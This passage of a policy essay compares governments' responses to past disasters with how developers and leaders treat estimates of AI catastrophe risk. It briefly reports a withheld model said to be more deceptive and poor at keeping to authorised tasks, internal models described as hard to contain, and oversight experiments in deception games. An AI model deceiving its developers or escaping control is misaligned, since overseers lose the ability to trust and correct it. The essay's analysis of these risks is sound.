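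Fear of blame probably mattered most. As the journalist James Fallows observed, nobody can prove that a politician who backs more security was wrong, but one who wanted less will be blamed for any future attack. Mueller and Stewart think politicians exaggerate the risk of being blamed. Ronald Reagan withdrew from Lebanon after a bombing killed 241 American servicemen, and he won re-election the next year. Britain spends proportionately less than half as much on homeland security as the United States. These examples are only partly convincing, because no terrorist attack in Britain, or in the United States under Reagan, killed thousands of people.

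The response also led to deaths. Mueller and Stewart estimate that about 2,300 more people died on American roads by the end of 2003 because travelers who were afraid to fly or wanted to avoid the extra screening drove instead. Like the German coal deaths, these happened one at a time, and hardly anyone connected them with the disaster.

### COVID-19 and risky virus research

In September 2019 the White House's Council of Economic Advisers warned that an influenza pandemic could kill half a million Americans and cost as much as $3.79 trillion. COVID-19 began a few months later and killed about 1.2 million Americans, roughly 400 times as many people as the September 11 attacks.

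Congress spent trillions of dollars on relief during the Covid-19 pandemic, and a government programme helped companies produce vaccines in less than a year. Preparing for the next pandemic attracted much less support. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years, but Congress provided only a small part of it. Even the full proposal would have amounted each year to less than an eighth of the increase in counterterrorism spending. By September 2021 at least 26 states had passed laws that permanently weakened public health powers, according to Kaiser Health News. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type developed fastest in 2020. The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement that year but postponed its most disputed part, on sharing virus samples and the vaccines developed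 from them. The United States had already announced its withdrawal from the organisation.

Governments have also struggled to regulate experiments that make viruses more dangerous. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each laboratory doing such work on influenza had between a 1-in-10,000 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year. They put expected deaths at between 2,000 and 1.4 million per laboratory per year. The virologist Ron Fouchier, who had done some of the best-known experiments, thought such an accident would happen less than once in 33 billion years. Because these estimates of the odds differed by a factor of millions, a leader could find an expert to support almost any policy.

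The United States stopped funding some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories. It resumed funding in 2017 under a review system. The possibility that COVID-19 came from a laboratory revived the argument. A new policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but that month President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and suspended funding for the most dangerous work until then. Officials missed the deadline. The rules have kept changing, although nobody has shown that such an experiment has caused a pandemic.

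### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had made the plane's software repeatedly push the nose down. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), estimated that without a fix the model might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, according to documents that a congressional committee released in 2019. That averages less than one a year, and Boeing expected to change the software within months. The FAA sent pilots new instructions and let the planes keep flying.

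In March 2019 another Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, and most other countries followed. The FAA at first said it saw no basis for grounding the plane, but President Trump announced an American grounding three days after the crash. The American grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing about $20 billion. The FAA allowed flights again after Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors and limited how strongly the software could act. Pilots also had to train in a simulator. Congress tightened the rules for approving new aircraft, and those changes remained after the grounding ended.

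The regulator had accepted a small risk of disaster for a few months, as a planner might, and the disaster happened. Politicians were angry but did not try to ban the plane permanently, because investigators had found a specific fault that engineers could repair.

### What makes a response last?

The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls sudden, rare and harmful events that officials and the public learn about at the same time "focusing events". In *After Disaster* (1997) he found that their influence depended heavily on who was ready to use them. After earthquakes, a community of scientists and engineers brought Congress proposals to reduce future damage. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, so the hearings focused more on relief. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil along the coast of Alaska, killing no one. Congress had argued about oil spills for well over a decade,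 and it passed a major law on them in 1990. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) adds that governments may change policy after a disaster without learning much about its causes.

| Disaster | Deaths | Culprit | Substitute | Organised support for lasting change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | None proven | Operators and plant design | Coal | Critics, and an industry afraid of another accident | Stricter regulation lasted |
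| Fukushima, as seen from Germany | None in Germany | Nuclear power | Coal, imports and renewables | A strong anti-nuclear movement | All reactors closed |
| September 11 | Nearly 3,000 | Al-Qaeda | Not needed | A new department and its contractors | Spending stayed high |
| COVID-19 | 1.2 million in the US | Disputed | None | Weak, with strong opposition to restrictions | Preparations fell short |
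| 737 MAX | 346 | Boeing | Other aircraft, for a while | Victims' families | Plane restored, rules tightened |

The number of deaths explains very little about how governments responded. The two nuclear accidents led to lasting change in countries where they caused no proven deaths, and the deadliest disaster in the table led to the least. Whether there was a clear culprit seems to explain more. Investigators could tell Boeing and the reactor operators what to fix, whereas Americans still argue about where COVID-19 came from. Germany could close its reactors because it had other sources of power, though the coal it burned instead was more dangerous. Airlines couldn't quickly replace hundreds of MAX aircraft, so everyone had a reason to repair them.

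Organised interests fit the pattern best. German opponents of nuclear power had campaigned since the 1970s and won a phase-out plan in 2000, so Merkel could return to that policy. The Department of Homeland Security, created after September 11, had its own budget to defend. Experts support pandemic preparedness, but few voters demand it, much as Healy and Malhotra found for flood defences.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Four causes, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, but the table has only five disasters. It is also easy to find a clear culprit or a strong lobby once the outcome is known. A fairer test would look for organised groups before a disaster happens and include the many forgotten accidents.

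The Fukushima accident in Japan comes closest to that test because many governments learned of it on the same day. France and Britain kept their nuclear programmes, while Germany, which had a much stronger anti-nuclear movement, closed its reactors. Japan had shut all of its reactors by May 2012. It ran two of them again from that July until September 2013, and in 2015 it began restarting reactors under new safety rules. While the reactors were idle, Japan had few cheap alternatives to imported fuel. Jarvis and colleagues cite evidence that the higher electricity prices led Japanese households to use less energy, and that more people died in very cold weather as a result.

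## What chance of an AI catastrophe have analysts and developers called acceptable?

Researchers and company leaders have published many estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe but have rarely said how large a chance they would accept. The few economists and philosophers who have calculated an acceptable chance got answers ranging from almost zero to 97 per cent. Regulators of reactors, chemical plants and aircraft had accident records to work from, and some stated how often a disaster of a given size would be acceptable.

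### What forecasters expect

Some of the newest estimates are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a survey from May and June 2026. The institute questioned AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have good records in forecasting contests. It asked about a catastrophe, caused directly by AI, that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's people within five years. The experts answered once for a future in which AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and again for one in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Their median answers were:

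| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that size from any cause by 2100 at 15 per cent if AI progresses rapidly, so AI would account for most of the danger. Forecasters disagreed about whether an AI disaster could get that large, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, while the median member of the public gave 35 per cent.

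The best-known survey dates from October 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT, when a team led by the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the results. One question asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Of the 1,321 people who received it, 47 per cent gave a chance of at least 10 per cent. Another 661 received a narrower version, which counted only catastrophes caused by human inability to control AI, and 51 per cent of them gave at least 10 per cent. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one, so differences of a few points in these surveys mean very little. The median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording.

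Other groups have given lower estimates. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert 3 per cent. Few AI experts took part, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for their median runs from about 0.5 to 10 per cent.

Some people inside the companies give much higher figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as giving a 10 to 25 per cent chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Anthropic's head of alignment, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly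 said 70 per cent within three years without government regulation or an agreement among companies to slow down. These figures cover different outcomes, periods and conditions, so they cannot be averaged into a single estimate.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the 2023 question. Their answer is close to that of human researchers, but it is hardly independent confirmation, since the models were trained on text in which people argue about this risk.

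### Why these are not failure rates

Rasmussen's team could estimate the probability of a reactor meltdown because they knew which parts could fail and roughly how often. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* why this method is hard to apply to AI. It assumes that engineers can list in advance the main ways a system might fail. But a general-purpose AI model works in open-ended settings, nobody can fully follow how it reaches its decisions, and it can fail in ways that hide the error.

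Analysts can still break a danger into steps. For a cyberattack, they might estimate the chance that an attacker breaks in, the chance that the attacker then gains control of the system, and so on, revising each figure as test results arrive. But experts would have to guess many of the numbers, and Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on good practice. People could partly check Rasmussen's estimate against years of reactor operation, but they will never be able to check an estimate of extinction against experience.

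A figure of 10 per cent therefore summarises somebody's judgement and should not be treated as a measured rate. Taken at face value, though, it's far above any limit in industrial safety. The median expert's 10 per cent under rapid progress comes to about 1 in 700 a year if spread evenly over the years to 2100. If the British neutral line were extended far beyond the factories that HSE had in mind, it would allow a disaster that killed 800 million people only once in 80 billion years.

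### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much risk a planner should accept if AI would also make everyone richer. He begins with an AI that raises consumption per person by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everybody. The planner decides how many years to run it. After *T* years, the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−0.01*T*), and the survivors consume e^(0.1*T*) times as much as people do today.

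The planner continues for another year as long as the extra growth is worth more than the lives at risk, which means δ × *v* is less than *g*. Here *g* is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts *v* at about 6 in the United States today, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000. With *g* at 10 per cent and δ at 1 per cent, the planner should stop when *v* reaches 10, which it eventually does because life becomes more valuable as people get richer.

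How soon it arrives depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number often written θ. If θ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, however rich people already are. If θ is 2, well-being has an upper limit. In Jones's model it equals 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, so it is 6 now and can never exceed 7. The value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when people are 57 per cent richer than today. The first three rows below are Jones's, and the last follows from his formula.

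| θ | Consumption when the planner stops | Years of AI growth | Total chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.06 times | 0.6 | 0.6% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, *g*/δ is only 5. That is below today's *v* of 6, so the planner never switches the AI on, even when θ is 1. Doubling the yearly risk therefore reduces the chance of extinction the planner accepts from one in three to zero, and Jones says his two values for the yearly risk are "completely made up".

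In a second model, the planner takes the whole risk at once, at the moment of adopting AI. Jones calculated the largest risk worth taking for three possible rewards:

| θ | 10 per cent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 per cent growth and lifespans of 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Once θ is 2 or more, no amount of wealth justifies much risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result: a planner with θ above 1 tolerates very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth. Longer lives change the answer because the planner is then risking years of life to gain more of them, and extra years do not lose value as extra consumption does. If the planner also cares more about the distant future, the difference between the two cases grows. When θ is 3, the acceptable risk for infinite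 consumption falls below 1 per cent, but it rises above 90 per cent if AI also doubles lifespans.

Jones points out that his planner treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Anyone who considers the first worse would set lower limits. The model also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. And it averages over people who would choose differently. A poor person has more to gain from growth than a rich person, and might sensibly accept a gamble that the rich person would refuse.

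### Surgery or roulette

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a much higher figure by counting years of life rather than money. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability *x*, life expectancy rises as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true when *x* is below about 97 per cent.

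Most of that tolerance comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be one in three. The limit for the full 1,400 years also drops, to about 44 per cent, if people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, which is Bostrom's middle assumption.

Bostrom does not recommend launching at once at such odds if a delay would make the technology safer. In many of his models, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years while researchers test the real system. He expects safety work to go fastest then. But the longer the pause, the more people die of ordinary causes, so he finds long delays worthwhile mainly when the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow.

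The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds Bostrom's calculation reckless. He objects that it counts only people alive today and replaces what people want with what would maximise their well-being. He suspects that if someone offered an average person a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse, the person would think the question mad. This is a guess, but a poll could easily test it. Haggstrom complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk.

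In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reply apparently by Bostrom concedes that, all things considered, he would not endorse counting only existing people. Another reply observes that governments usually take a narrower view still, since they care little about future generations or foreigners. That describes governments fairly but is a weak defence of the calculation. Few people would accept killing 97 of every 100 people so that the other three could live for 1,400 years, yet the calculation implies that this would be worthwhile, because the average life would rise from 40 years to 42.

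### Three in a million

Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, reportedly set a far stricter limit. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might get hot enough to start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen in the air and burn up the atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found Teller's assumptions too pessimistic, but Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Compton. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck described an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*. By her account, he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

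There are good reasons to doubt the number. Buck published it 17 years after the event. In his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton says that the bombs must never be made without a firm and reliable conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea, which sounds like a demand for near certainty. In a 1946 report, Teller and two colleagues found that burning air would always lose energy faster than it gained it. That gives a margin of safety, not a probability. Bethe later insisted that the reaction was impossible. Compton apparently never corrected Buck before he died in 1962, but "three in a million" may have been his way of saying "practically none".

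With about 2.3 billion people alive, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone was an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, fewer than died in the war on an average day. A planner who wanted only to minimise expected deaths would have accepted a much larger risk to end the war a week sooner. If Compton meant his figure literally, he seems to have been as unwilling to risk this catastrophe as any of Bundy's political leaders, even though he never had to face voters.

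The physicist Max Tegmark has since used the term "Compton constant" for the probability that a race to build human-level AI ends with humans losing control of the earth, which he has put at about 90 per cent. Compton's reported figure was the most risk he would accept, whereas Tegmark's is an estimate of the risk people are running. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Tegmark and three MIT students, measured how often weaker AI models could supervise stronger ones in games of deception and persuasion. When the stronger model had a large advantage, oversight succeeded only about half the time in the game where it worked best and about a tenth of the time in the game where it worked worst. These results fall well short of establishing the 90 per cent estimate.

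### What developers have written down

Twelve companies have published safety frameworks that describe how they will find and limit catastrophic risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

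None of the twelve stated a risk tolerance that combined a harm's severity with its likelihood. Several described only the harm. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI set its misuse threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Meta listed outcomes to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. It set no acceptance criteria for AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, because it considered its thresholds for that danger exploratory.

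A threshold of 100 deaths means little without a maximum acceptable probability. The British and Dutch limits on the probability of a chemical accident of that size differed by a factor of a thousand, and an AI company could adopt either and still claim to take 100 deaths seriously.

Stelling and colleagues also found almost no sign that companies had asked outsiders or the public how much risk was acceptable. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick a model into helping with an attack. The researchers assessed only what the companies had written, so actual practice may be better or worse. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

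Most companies rely instead on capability thresholds. They promise stronger safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung defend part of this approach in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold would cap, in percentage points, how much a model may raise the chance of, for example, a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage. They think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, but that nobody can yet estimate such risks reliably. They therefore recommend that companies choose a risk threshold first, use it to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and make day-to-day decisions by testing for those capabilities. SaferAI's evidence suggests that companies have mostly not chosen a risk threshold, which leaves outsiders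 unable to tell whether a capability threshold is strict or lax.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also names no acceptable probability of catastrophe. A company that signs it must set its own acceptance criteria for each major risk, including help with biological weapons and loss of control over AI. It must define measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. It must also leave a margin for error, justify its choices, and hold back or withdraw a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. The Code asks for "state of the art" risk modelling but, as Jackson and colleagues note, does not define the term. The company's own staff are therefore the first to judge how much risk the public should run, although Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung thought that regulators should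 make that judgement.

### Decisions about releases

Companies do sometimes hold models back. Reuters reported in September 2026 (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, a safety chief at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Giving up a finished model is expensive, so this decision is better evidence of a real limit than anything in a framework.

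It shows little about where the limit lies, however, because OpenAI explained the decision by test results and gave no probability of harm. In November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, according to its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). If the standard in use is roughly "no worse than the last model", it can keep the risk from growing, but relying on it means assuming that the risk was acceptable to begin with.

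Anthropic has moved away from a fixed limit. In 2023 it promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its models' abilities outran its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if one careful developer stopped while others went ahead. That November, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that cites the decision as a reason to call Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web covered the statement in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

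Someone who accepts Anthropic's argument can put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent and keep building. Suppose the chance is 20 per cent if a careful company drops out and 18 per cent if it stays in the race. Staying then saves an expected 2 per cent of humanity, about 160 million people, so a planner who minimised expected loss would stay. Amodei's estimate therefore does not show how much risk he would accept if the choice were his alone. But every developer that thinks itself more careful than its rivals can make the same calculation. If five companies do, all five keep going, and the total risk may be one that none of them would have chosen. Stelling and colleagues found a related problem in the frameworks. Several companies measure their risks against what competitors are doing, so standards could fall across the industry.

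Some people who work on the models are no longer comfortable with this. In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI did not believe their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). In internal tests, the companies had found that models far more powerful than their public ones were hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. "Many" is vague, and the report is not a staff survey, but these employees have seen test results that outside forecasters have not.

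They were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. A model that can write code, run experiments and break into other computer systems can do harm before any customer uses it. A company whose only decision is whether to release such a model has therefore already accepted part of the risk.

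## How have political leaders treated estimates of AI risk?

No head of government has banned frontier AI because it might cause a catastrophe. A leader who reacted to that possibility the way Bundy said leaders react to a bomb would ban it. Others might accept it as a background danger, as Cold War presidents accepted some yearly risk of nuclear war, or dismiss it because experts disagree. Since 2023, most leaders have partly accepted the risk and partly dismissed it. By late 2026, though, the US government was reportedly holding back some models in secret while its president dismissed the danger in public.

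### From Bletchley to Paris

Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, discussed AI risk in a London speech in October 2023, a few days before he hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. He quoted a statement by hundreds of AI experts that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He accepted that humanity might lose control of AI in the most extreme cases, but called this "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over" and noted that some experts thought it would never happen. He said Britain would not rush to regulate, and instead set up a public institute to test new models.

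Sunak called the danger unlikely without giving a figure, and his officials had not published one. In a paper that month, the Government Office for Science said only that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat. The government's *National Risk Register* (2023) gives probability bands for acute risks, such as 5 to 25 per cent over five years for a pandemic. It lists AI among "chronic" risks, which have no band, so a minister could not use it to compare the risk from AI with that of a pandemic.

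At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that advanced models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they set no limit on the risk. They came closer to doing so in Seoul in May 2024, when 27 countries and the EU promised to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless developers reduced them. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no such thresholds. J. D. Vance, the US vice president, said there that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how these meetings turned from safety to sovereignty, investment and adoption. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in the same month as the Paris summit. Its Labour government had promised binding rules for the most powerful models but had not introduced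 a bill by the end of 2025.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines risk much as a planner would, as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, but it does not set a limit on how much risk is acceptable. The Act bans some practices outright, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, because legislators objected to the practices themselves. Companies may sell a model with "systemic risk", the category that includes catastrophes, provided they assess and reduce the danger. European leaders knew about the warnings when they wrote these rules. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had quoted the same extinction statement as Sunak in her annual address in September 2023.

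Xi Jinping's public statements on AI risk have been about human control rather than probability. In November 2024, he and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, a rule that requires no estimate of probability. At the White House in September 2026, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). China still lets its companies build frontier models, so Xi tolerates whatever risk he thinks they carry.

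### What Trump said and what his government did

In the weeks before that meeting, Donald Trump had to respond to high estimates of the risk from AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton then called a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade "not unreasonable". Anthropic's Evan Hubinger gave a figure of more than 10 per cent the same week.

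On 10 September reporters asked Trump whether he was concerned about human extinction from AI. "No, I don't have any," he replied, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). He was worried about losing to China, and put the American lead at about a year. Within days he called the fears a hoax and said the only guardrails the country needed were a smart president and the United States itself, according to Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026). Later that month he argued that the same people had made gloomy predictions before, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

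A forecaster's record is a fair reason to doubt a forecast, but the length of the American lead is also an uncertain estimate, and Trump repeated it without apparent doubt. His selective doubt suggests that his stated reason, staying ahead of China, was his real one.

Trump's government took several precautions within four weeks of his saying he had no concerns. The United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Six American companies signed a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. Trump then created a "Super Intelligence Force" and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence,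 in charge. In December, the force and the companies set deadlines of 31 December for hiring the auditors and January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

The government may have gone much further in private. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the National Security Agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. He writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He doesn't name the models or his sources. But in *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) also describe approval before release as the administration's current approach.

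VandeHei says it is unclear why the administration keeps this quiet. It may partly want to avoid blame. Trump would share the blame if a model he had publicly approved did harm, and if he publicly blocked one, he would have to explain why he had called the danger a hoax. If the account is right, his public statements are a poor guide to how much risk his government will accept. In public, Cold War leaders often sounded more willing to run nuclear risks than they were in private.

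Officials seem to have responded more to what models could do than to estimates of catastrophic risk. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change in their attitude to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. For months before, they had dismissed concerns about national security and concentrated on overriding state safety laws. The September accord is harder to explain by what models could do. Public alarm about extinction may have contributed, since the accord came about three weeks after Coxon's resignation and shortly before the midterm elections.

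### The encryption warning

The government responded more firmly to a narrower danger, that AI could help break encryption. Encryption protects payments, messages and state secrets with mathematical problems that computers cannot solve in any useful time. According to VandeHei, in private talks that had been going on since the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

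The administration asked the companies to pause this work, though VandeHei says it is unclear whether all of them did. The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA also wanted to limit further research to a small team coordinating with the agency, but *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the agency was weighing limits.

In a public warning on 2 December, three federal bodies, including the NSA, said there was no immediate and widespread threat. But a separate NSA notice that day called the findings "a significant threat" to systems that guard sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). A bank could not learn from either description how likely an attack is or how soon one might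 come.

Three days later the two companies issued a joint statement (Anthropic 2026). Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics, but they did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They also planned to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

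The statement did not announce a pause. It cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. If China is likely to make the discoveries soon on its own, a pause would mainly delay defenders. If China is years behind, stealing the American research could give it an attack it would not otherwise have, so a pause makes more sense.

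A rival can steal an attack on encryption and use it at once, so being first offers less protection. Competition with China was therefore an argument for restraint here, though in September Trump had used it to argue against guardrails.

This case comes closest to matching the prediction that a leader will refuse a risk before any harm occurs. But it was a request rather than a prohibition, and it covered only one line of research. It also required much less of the government than a decision about extinction would. The NSA has its own mathematicians to check such a finding. Part of the danger was to the government's own secrets, and engineers already had a replacement. A president has no comparable check or remedy for a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

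### Four bills in Congress

Congress has moved more slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on frontier AI that would each create a Commerce Department regulator with power to block dangerous models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a more drastic bill in September (Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, 2026), but none of these four bills has become law.

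| Bill | What triggers government action | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version (Trahan) | An evaluation by an independent organisation points to a dangerous model | The government could block the model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | A developer wants to release an advanced model | The developer would need the government's approval first |
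| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government testers examine a model before anyone uses it, even inside the company | The government could block a model that failed its standards or seemed unacceptably dangerous |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A system is superintelligent or has one of the listed "precursor" traits | The system would be illegal, and advanced AI development would pause |

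The Sanders and Casar bill treats the danger as intolerable, so it doesn't need a probability. The other three assume that some models are safe enough, but Hashim and colleagues describe no numerical risk tolerance in any of them. Under the SAFE draft, the commerce secretary would judge whether a model seemed unacceptably dangerous, so one secretary might refuse a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe while another might accept 1 in 20.

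The SAFE draft would also let the government limit how quickly capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Hubinger's estimate of 10 per cent in a decade were right and the risk were the same every year, the chance of extinction during those 18 months would be about 1.6 per cent.

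California's existing law, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It sets no probability at which a risk becomes "material". The single-incident condition builds catastrophe aversion into the definition, because a model that killed 51 people at once would count even though one that killed 500 people separately would not. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act omitted that condition, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, so deaths in separate incidents might have counted too.

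Legislators may have avoided specifying an acceptable probability of catastrophe because nobody can measure that probability reliably. Specifying one would also be politically dangerous, because opponents could calculate the expected deaths. For example, a rule that tolerated a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone would accept an expected loss of about 800,000 lives. Officials who use a phrase like "unacceptably dangerous" can accept the same risk without stating it.

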